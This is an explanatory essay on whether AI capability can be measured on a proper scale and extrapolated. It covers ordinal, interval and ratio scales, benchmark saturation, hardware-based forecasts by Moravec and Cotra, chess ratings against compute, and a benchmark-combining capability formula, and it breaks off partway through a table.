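# Can the sophistication of AI be measured, plotted and extrapolated?

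## What a quantity needs before it can be plotted and extrapolated

In ordinary speech, the sophistication of an AI system is its overall capability. People often use the word as though it named an amount. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* links shorter forecast timelines for human-level AI to the way "AI's sophistication has scaled". Many forecasters plot past progress against time, fit a line through the points, and extend it to predict when AI systems will do something they cannot do yet. The newsletter Understanding AI did this with the length of the programming tasks that language models can complete. If that length kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete month-long tasks in 2028.

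The horizontal axis of such a plot shows calendar time. The vertical axis is harder to define because sophistication, unlike temperature or the number of transistors on a chip, has no agreed unit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives several reasons. People want to know many things about an AI system, and these only partly overlap. Further training changes the system, so a second measurement may not be of the same object as the first. Testers can't measure capability directly, so they infer it from performance on tasks, and good performance in one domain may not carry over to another.

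None of this proves that sophistication is unmeasurable. AI systems can't be combined in a way that adds up their sophistication, as laying two rods end to end adds up their lengths. Temperatures don't add up either, since two cups of water at 30 degrees make a jug at 30 degrees. Physicists still built a temperature scale from reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and a rule for marking off equal steps between them. Many scales rest on this kind of consensus, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, but there is no such consensus for AI. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, shows how much freedom this leaves evaluators. One theory of capability yields an average score, while another yields an estimate of which skills a system has mastered, and the two results can't be compared directly.

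### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for such problems grew out of a dispute among British scientists. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Their test case was a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stevens, who argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the deadlock was over the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed that measuring is assigning numbers to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different types of scale. Three of his types matter for plotting AI progress.

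An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show how far the second runner was behind the winner. Stevens's own example was the hardness of minerals, which geologists number from 1 to 10 without claiming that the steps are equal. Anyone can replace the numbers on an ordinal scale with others that keep the same order. This is called an order-preserving transformation, and it leaves every ranking intact but can stretch or shrink the gaps, as squaring does to positive numbers.

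An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, adds equal steps. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same rises are 36 degrees (68 to 104) and 18 degrees (50 to 68), so the first is still twice the second. But the ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against calling an object at 60 °C twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, those readings are 140 and 86, so the ratio is no longer two to one. The only permitted changes to an interval scale have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive.

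A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length does. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit, because units on a ratio scale can differ only by a positive constant factor, x′ = ax.

A claim about progress is meaningful only if it stays true under every change to the numbers that their scale permits. "This model is better than that one" needs only an ordinal scale. "Progress is speeding up" needs an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of two steps. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale, and so does exponential growth in the strict sense, where a quantity rises by the same percentage every year.

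Figures in the newsletter Understanding AI show how easily a claim about the length of tasks becomes a claim about their difficulty. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could complete tasks that take a human programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours. Three hours is 10,800 seconds, so the tasks had become 5,400 times as long, and that ratio is valid because durations have a true zero. Understanding AI also describes the tasks as 5,400 times "harder", but puts the word in quotation marks. Taken literally, the claim would require a ratio scale of difficulty on which difficulty rises in proportion to time.

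Statisticians have argued over Stevens's scheme since he published it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it as a guide for statistical software. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results from averages that their ordinal data do not strictly allow. That is a fair defence of averaging when the steps between ranks are roughly equal, but not when nobody knows how unequal they are.

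### Four models on three scales

Suppose developers release one AI model a year for four years, and each model beats all the earlier ones. Three evaluators score the models.

| Year | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 75 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 87.5 |

The models rank in the same order on all three scales, because each scale is an order-preserving transformation of the others (a score on Scale B is 2 raised to the score on Scale A). Plotted against time, the scores on Scale A form a straight line, those on Scale B an exponential curve, and those on Scale C a curve that flattens as it nears 100. If the evaluators have observed only which model beats which, they have no basis for choosing one scale over the others, so they can't yet say whether progress is steady, exponential or slowing.

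Averages are also unreliable, because their ranking can change with the scale. Suppose one laboratory built the models of years 1 and 4, and a rival built those of years 2 and 3. Their averages tie at 2.5 on Scale A. The first laboratory leads by 9 to 6 on Scale B, but the rival leads by 62.5 to 43.75 on Scale C.

Continuing the pattern on each scale gives 5, 32 and 93.75 for year 5. These forecasts agree, because all three values describe the same model. Forecasts disagree when a forecaster assumes a trend that the scale does not justify. For example, someone who adds last year's gain of 8 points on Scale B will predict 24, which is only about 4.6 on Scale A. A forecaster can also turn any record that always rises into a straight line by choosing a suitable scale after seeing the data, so a straight line is evidence of regular progress only if there were independent reasons for choosing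 that scale.

### Muehlhauser's two conditions

Even a sound scale may be useless for forecasting if no point on it corresponds to the event people care about. In *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that progress on a useful measure must be regular enough to extrapolate, and that a given level on it must reliably imply that what he called Strong AI has arrived. He knew of no measure that met both conditions.

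He had reasons to look for one. Simple extrapolation was hard to beat in a large collection of pundits' political predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had gathered. Within AI, it also worked for computer chess. In 1989 David Levy asked the participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. One named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed too late, with guesses as late as 2056, and one said never. Forecasters who extended the trend were almost exactly right.

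Chess meets both conditions with unusual ease. Programs had improved regularly for two decades, and the champion's strength is a point on the scale that players use to rate programs. Each candidate measure for AI in general failed one of the conditions. Computing power per dollar had grown very regularly, but no amount of hardware guarantees that anyone has written the software. The share of human abilities that machines can match seems closer to the target, but Muehlhauser saw no clear way to divide human abilities into units or to weight them, and software progress seemed irregular to him.

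His condition about arrival requires only an ordinal scale, since a threshold can be set on one. His other condition, regularity, requires more, because whether a record looks regular depends on how the numbers are spaced.

### Inputs and outputs

Muehlhauser's contrast between hardware and abilities is one case of a wider distinction between inputs and outputs. Inputs are what developers put into an AI system, such as chips, data, researchers' time and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Outputs are what the system can then do. Inputs are much easier to measure. OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* names algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI and calls compute "unusually quantifiable". It traces a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between an image-recognition network of 2012 and a Go program of 2017. That ratio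 is legitimate because operations can be counted, but it doesn't show that the Go program was 300,000 times as sophisticated. OpenAI claimed only to have measured "one input to AI progress".

Perrier's examples of scale types show the same divide between inputs and outputs. Training time, energy consumption and the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) have true zeros and sit on ratio scales. Leaderboard rank is ordinal. For an interval scale, he gives a capability score from a statistical model, which he labels hypothetical. Nearly all the quantities with equal units are therefore inputs, while sophistication is an output.

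The relationship between inputs and outputs can also change. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Muehlhauser notes that Deep Junior reached that level in 2003 with a hundredth of the computing power. A forecaster who tracked only hardware would have missed the change. Inputs still matter for forecasts, because a trend in outputs may depend on them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from two exponential trends since 2019, one in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete and one in compute, and treats the growth in compute as arguably the cause of the growth in task length. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in task length.

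### Benchmarks and saturation

Evaluators usually measure the outputs of AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A well-known example is MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. A benchmark score is a ratio quantity when it counts correct answers, since 80 is twice 40, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of the knowledge behind them. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 classification in which Stevens listed raw scores, along with the hardness of minerals, as examples of ordinal measurement.

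A benchmark also has a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a very good model and an even better one both score 100%, so the benchmark can only distinguish models in between. Models improve so fast that they spend little time in that range. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

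*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. Dividing this gap by the statistical noise expected in it gives R, and the index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. If the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, the paper's deliberately cautious formula puts the noise at about 4 points. R is then roughly 0.5 and the index 0.78, which the paper classes as high. If the scores were 60% and 40%, the index would be close to zero. The index can also be high when the leading models have similar scores well below the ceiling, which the paper calls stagnation.

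Of the 60 language-model benchmarks examined, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because of the index's formula, in which more questions mean less noise. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but there were only four private benchmarks.

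Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but it makes a trend line hard to interpret, because scores flatten at the top of the test whether or not AI progress has slowed. Developers then stop reporting scores on the test, and a record that leaves out later, more capable models cannot show a long-run trend. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models have passed 90 on MMLU and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no MMLU score, although cost or marketing could also explain the omission.

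There are five main answers to what the vertical axis should show instead. Some forecasters plot the growth of hardware as a proxy for the growth of intelligence. Theorists have tried to define machine intelligence mathematically, so that every system would in principle have a value. Others combine results from many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A fourth group measures a task by how long skilled humans take to complete it, and an AI system by the length of task it can complete, called its time horizon. Sceptics say that evaluators can rank AI systems but cannot measure the distances between them.

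## Forecasts that use hardware growth as a stand-in

Computing power avoids most of the trouble with units because operations per second are measured on a ratio scale, and the record is long. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec charted the calculating speed that $1,000 could buy since 1900. By 1940 mechanical calculators were a thousand times faster than calculation by hand, and over the next forty years the amount of computation available at a given cost grew a millionfold. The doubling time shortened from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. This acceleration came despite engineers' warnings in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their physical limits.

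Any AI program also needs hardware to run on, whatever its method. Moravec went further and argued that hardware had determined how fast AI progressed all along. In his own field, robot vision, a computer running at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) could track a white line. At 10 MIPS programs could follow complex grey patches, at 100 MIPS they could follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS seemed enough to find objects in clutter.

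Moravec used the same argument to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and more groups shared it. From 1990 the power of these machines doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive long distances. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had instead thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

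### From the retina to a date

Moravec needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn hardware growth into a forecast. He started with the retina, because neuroscientists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

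AI programs had about 500 MIPS of computing power in 1998, which was short of the brain's level by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. They would reach that level around 2016 if computing power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough in the 2020s. He chose a low price because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person.

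Large errors about the brain's power change the forecast date relatively little. If the brain were ten times as powerful as Moravec thought, computers would need 3.3 more doublings to match it, which would take five years at 18 months each. That helps to explain why forecasters who disagreed widely about the brain still named similar dates. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) recounts a 1999 forecast by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

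| Forecaster | Operations per second for a brain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | Enough power in about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Enough power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Enough power in a $1,000 computer in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁶ | Human-level AI in 2029 |

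Moravec raised his estimate tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because he switched from scaling up the retina by number of neurons to scaling it up by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His date for the cheap machine hardly changed, because computing costs had meanwhile fallen faster. He also compared his 1998 figure with Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game, but the comparison is weak support because he had not measured that fraction.

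Moravec also used operations per second to rate machines against animals. He put a self-driving vehicle with 100 MIPS level with a housefly, and in 2004 he compared a robot vehicle with a billion operations per second to a guppy. On this scale, sophistication would have a unit and a true zero. But an animal's rating is the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic it, and that computer can do so only if someone has written the program. Muehlhauser wrote in a 2016 study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that computers had probably matched a honeybee's computing power for quite a while, but that nobody knew how to build tiny robots that could find their own energy and build homes in the wild.

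### From running a brain to training a model

Moravec's figure is the computing speed needed to run a finished mind. It leaves out the computation needed to produce one. In modern AI, producing a system takes far more computation than running it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could run on a medium-sized computer, but training it on one would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the method around training compute. Her report on "biological anchors" forecast when transformative AI, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander went through the report step by step in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra put the brain's speed at about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, with a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. She multiplied this by ten, in case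 AI systems use computation less efficiently than brains, to get 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A Japanese supercomputer could already run at ten times that speed, so the hardware to run such a model existed.

She then estimated the total computation needed to train a model of that size. That total depends heavily on how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well, so she made separate estimates for minutes, hours and years. She added three estimates based on other parts of biology and gave each of the six a weight.

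| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized model, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The childhood figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and by 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal, which treats every animal as a nematode worm. The highest estimate is 10¹⁷ times the lowest.

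Cotra compared these requirements with the computation that a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of national income. She also added a new factor, algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. She expected that requirement to halve every two to three years.

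A simplified version of the calculation starts from the 10³³ FLOP anchor. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, it falls to 2.5 × 10³² FLOP by 2025. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy four times as much in 2025, so a $1 billion run would have 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is too little by a factor of 625,000, or about 19 doublings. Cheaper computation, better algorithms and higher spending together add 1.3 doublings a year, which closes the gap around 2040. Cotra's full model also assigns probability to much larger requirements, with a wide margin around each one. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

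### Hardware without software

The oldest objection to these forecasts is that people might acquire enough hardware and still not have solved the software problem. As MIRI notes, the novelist Vernor Vinge conceded this in 2003 when he reprinted a 1993 article in which he had used hardware trends to predict strong AI by 2023. The economist Robin Hanson's version is "AI takes software, not just hardware."

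Alexander illustrated the objection with a story about a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he decides that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length roughly every 18 years. The scientist takes the Moon to be 350 kilometres across, which is too small by a factor of ten. He calculates that ships need 10.8 doublings to reach that size and arrives at 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admits he fudged the numbers to get that date. The scientist wrongly assumes that spaceflight depends on the size of ships, when it depended on someone working out how to build rockets.

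Astral Codex Ten explains that Cotra's report answers this objection by arguing that computation and understanding can partly replace each other. A programmer with no insight into Go could in principle search every possible game, and a researcher with no theory of intelligence could rerun something like evolution. Better algorithms then reduce the computation needed, which her term for algorithmic progress represents. This argument is better for setting an upper limit on the computation needed than for predicting a date, since a full search of Go would take far more computation than the whole world has. Still, the analogy with the *Great Eastern* is unfair in one respect, because AI systems had improved as developers gave them more computation, whereas building a larger ship had not brought anyone closer to reaching space.

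Software progress may also depend on hardware, as Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). More computing power lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worthwhile to use algorithms that were useless on small machines. Computing power had also grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. Shulman concluded that a forecaster who relies on inputs should include labour and time but give computing power the most weight.

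In an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI rejected the comparison with the brain altogether. He argued that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People know that brains and chips use energy differently, and he saw no reason to think that they use computation alike. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems improved steadily as their useful power consumption rose, and if they began to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of consumption. He thought computation had that kind of record. His reply gives a reason to plot computation, but it doesn't show that AI will reach the human level when it uses as much computation as the brain.

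Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady rate of improvement could represent the invention of new methods. He argued that Cotra's assumptions imply something absurd, that programmers using only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the professional-level Go program, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each algorithm benefits from extra computation only up to a point and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. Hardware could then account for most of the gains even though old algorithms could never have used the extra computing power. Vanessa Kosoy found it suspicious that this explanation requires a smooth relationship between computation and performance to persist across very different algorithms.

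His last complaint was that the median date in Cotra's 2020 report, 2052, fit a saying he attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead. Matthew Barnett tested the saying by fitting a line to past forecasts, and the fit was poor. It improved when he left out every prediction later than 2100, a step he called super arbitrary.

### How the forecasts fared

Moravec's 1988 hardware prediction came true early. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. He later reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that exceeded that speed. Alexander says the speed was reached in 2008, which is still before 2010.

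People disagree about whether Moravec also predicted AI by 2010. Yudkowsky and Alexander both treated 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano replied with the sentence he took to be the source, which gives dates only for the hardware. Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030. If Moravec did mean 2010, he was wrong. Vinge's date of 2023 has also passed, and Kurzweil's 2029 is still to come.

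Muehlhauser cites an estimate that by 2015 anyone could pay about $3 an hour to rent as much computing power as Moravec attributed to the brain. There was no human-level AI to run on it, as Vinge had warned. In 2009 Moravec expected that buying a machine that powerful for $1,000 would not be possible for another 20 to 30 years, later than the 2020s date he had forecast in 1998.

AI developers have since passed the figure for the brain's training computation too. Erdil dates the first training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount for one human childhood, to about 2023. He concluded in 2025 that since AI developers could match the brain's speed, its training computation and, on most tasks, its data, their algorithms must be worse than the brain's. He still defends reasoning from the brain, because its existence shows that those amounts are enough for a sufficiently good algorithm. The unknown is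 how much computation it will take to find one.

Erdil's estimate of that unknown gives a probability instead of a date. Developers had so far used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵. He assumed that the required amount was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between those two totals. If developers' total computation grew a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it would cover three more orders of magnitude out of at least 15, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halved this to 10% for human-level AI by 2030 to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true figure was higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

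Some forecasters judge the early predictions more favourably. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg with a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. Moravec says many AI researchers of the 1990s expected human-level AI to take centuries. The favourable verdict assumes that human-level AI will arrive fairly soon. These forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate how much computation is needed, because they consider trends in benchmark results to be better evidence.

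Cotra's forecast can be checked in more detail because she stated each input separately. Alexander returned to it in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its assumptions with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, though she ignored the growing length of training runs. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch's figure was 3 times.

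In the simplified calculation for the 10³³ anchor, that correction moves the date from about 2040 to about 2030, assuming algorithms become three times as efficient each year and everything else stays the same. Crox got a similar result from a fuller model, Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's work. It had pointed to 2043, but gave 2030 when he used Epoch's figures.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, but assumed slower progress than it had found because she expected general AI to be harder to improve than a narrow task. Alexander had not spotted the danger in 2022 either. He changed several of her assumptions at once, making algorithms improve faster but also making the price of computation fall more slowly and lowering the limit on spending. These changes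 partly cancelled out, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

One reader of the 2026 review suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable date in the 2050s, and that Cotra would have adjusted other parts of the forecast if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been different. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that she had used the only study of its kind, and so had little choice about the number. The reader pointed out that when she later shortened her forecast, she made about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Neither argument shows what would have happened with a different study.

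In a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questioned Cotra's starting point, her estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. Cotra had based it partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argued that these comparisons contain almost no information about those algorithms and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

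Alexander sums up the error by saying that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, but it actually got 10.7 times better. Both numbers refer to effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), so they measure an input and not how capable the resulting systems are.

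## How much performance added computing power buys

Forecasting AI performance requires knowing both how fast effective compute is growing and how much each increase improves performance. Computer chess provides the longest test of this second relationship, because programs are rated on the games they play, regardless of the hardware they run on.

### A straight line in chess

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially. Felten saw this as an example of exponential growth in the inputs to AI producing only linear growth in the output. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also reports steady progress in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's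 ratings from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress.

Felten's vertical axis shows Elo ratings, which use a system that Arpad Elo proposed and chess officials adopted for human players. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%.

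The same formula also gives the odds, meaning the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's. For a lead of d points, the odds are 10^(d/400), so a lead of 100 points gives about 1.8 to 1, 400 gives 10 to 1, and 800 gives 100 to 1. In Felten's data, chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a straight line, by about 50 points a year. Their odds against a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially, rising by about a third every year and multiplying about 5,600-fold over 30 years.

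Felten's readers objected on these grounds, and he replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that an exponentiated rating, which he called ExpElo, would predict results exactly as well as Elo. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter, Sami Liedes, answered that chess players can only be ranked in order, so any curve of their progress is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

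Match results show how far apart players are as well as their order, which Liedes overlooked. If A's odds of beating B are 10 to 1, and B's odds of beating C are 10 to 1, Elo's formula predicts that A's odds of beating C are 100 to 1, and anyone can test this by having A play C. But the distances are less stable than the formula implies. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, compared two versions of the leading chess program Stockfish released eight years apart. The Stockfish team's tests of new versions against old ones put them 631 Elo points apart, which means odds of about 38 to 1. A rating list that includes many other programs puts them 379 points apart, or about 9 to 1.

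The straight line can't continue forever, because no program can play better than perfectly. Felten imagined a player who makes a wrong move once in every two games. That player would draw half the games against a perfect opponent and so score at least 25%, which means perfect play is rated at most about 200 points above that player. He cited research that placed perfect play near 3600, when the best programs were rated 3400 to 3500, and expected the line to flatten within a few years.

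### Old programs on new machines

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs' ratings with the computing power they used. From 1957 to 2019, programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year and used 38% more computing power each year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Deep Blue's designers had estimated a similar gain, 200 points, when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov.

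A logarithmic relationship makes sense in a game where programs search ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means evaluating a million. Each further move requires ten times as many evaluations. Similar patterns appear in other fields. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* reports that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 246 points in Go and cuts the temperature error in weather forecasting by a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

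Tenfold computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by four, so the odds are proportional to computing power raised to about the 0.6 power. In an argument CITP published with the original graph, Felten tried to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. He supposed that a machine's skill at designing other machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, as Elo rises with the logarithm of computing power. Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. If design skill behaves like the odds instead, intelligence grows roughly as T to the power of 2.5. If it behaves like the square of the odds, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. The chess record fits all three assumptions equally well, so it can't settle whether an explosion is possible.

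Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But programmers were improving their software in the same years that chips got faster, so a line fitted to ratings and computing power counts those software gains as hardware gains. Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, citing engineers' experiments that prove more computing power improves performance. Those experiments don't show how many of the 242 points come from the hardware.

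Running an old program on a new computer separates the effect of hardware from that of software. On modern hardware, hippke played Rebel 6, a program rated 2415 on a 1994 computer, against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put its rating on the modern hardware at about 2689. Roughly 200 times the computing power had added 274 points, about half of the 557 predicted by the trend that Thompson and colleagues found. The gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on a new one was 1,215 points, so hardware accounted for 23% of it and software for 77%. These percentages are rough because so few games were drawn and the ratings come from different lists. For the two Stockfish versions, eight years apart, hardware accounted for about half the gap on the broader rating list.

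hippke's explanation for the difference is that a fixed program gains less and less from each further increase in computing power, so the share due to hardware falls as the interval gets longer. The straight line in the chess record joins many different programs, and none of them would have stayed on it with faster chips alone. This is close to what Mark Xu suggested in the debate about Cotra's forecast, that new algorithms raise the point at which extra computation stops helping.

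The software gain can also be expressed in computing power. To match Stockfish 13, the version from eight years earlier needed about 32 times as much computing power, and Rebel needed about 800 times as much. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer of 1994, three years before IBM reached that level with a supercomputer.

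### From prediction error to capability

Language models have no equivalent of a chess tournament that goes back to the 1950s. Researchers first related their performance to compute through loss, which measures the error in a model's predictions of the next piece of a text. In 2020 OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, a regularity known as a scaling law. The magazine Asterisk puts the drop at about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, halving the loss takes almost a million times as much compute.

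An 11% drop in loss has no obvious meaning for someone who wants to know what a model can do. GPT-2 could write coherent sentences but drifted into repetitive noise after about a paragraph, while GPT-3 could reliably stay on topic. Users noticed that difference, but they could not have inferred it from a loss figure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related compute to capability instead. They estimated a single capability score, C, for each model from its results on many benchmarks, and proposed the formula

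C = k ln F + b.

F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm, so multiplying F by a given factor always adds the same amount to C. The constant k determines the size of that increase. The term b represents the quality of the algorithms, and with a higher b, a model reaches the same capability with less compute.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models made by Meta. Models in the same family share data and algorithms but differ in compute, so differences in their scores should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Raising GPT-4's score of 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 through compute alone would take about 500 times as much compute.

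Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With C fixed, that rise cuts the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Ho and colleagues give a very wide range for this factor, from 1 (no progress) to 50.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. With k = 0.168, this growth adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year. On these figures, compute and algorithms contribute about equally and together add 0.57 units a year, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues observed among the leading models.

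The match doesn't confirm the formula, because the two parts have to add up to roughly the observed trend whatever value k has. Ho and colleagues calculated b by subtracting k ln F from each model's capability score, so b contains everything that compute doesn't explain. Each row of the following table uses the k from one Llama family, and the sums hardly differ.

| Family | k | Yearly gain from fivefold compute | Yearly rise in b | Sum | Yearly fall in compute needed |
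|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5-fold |
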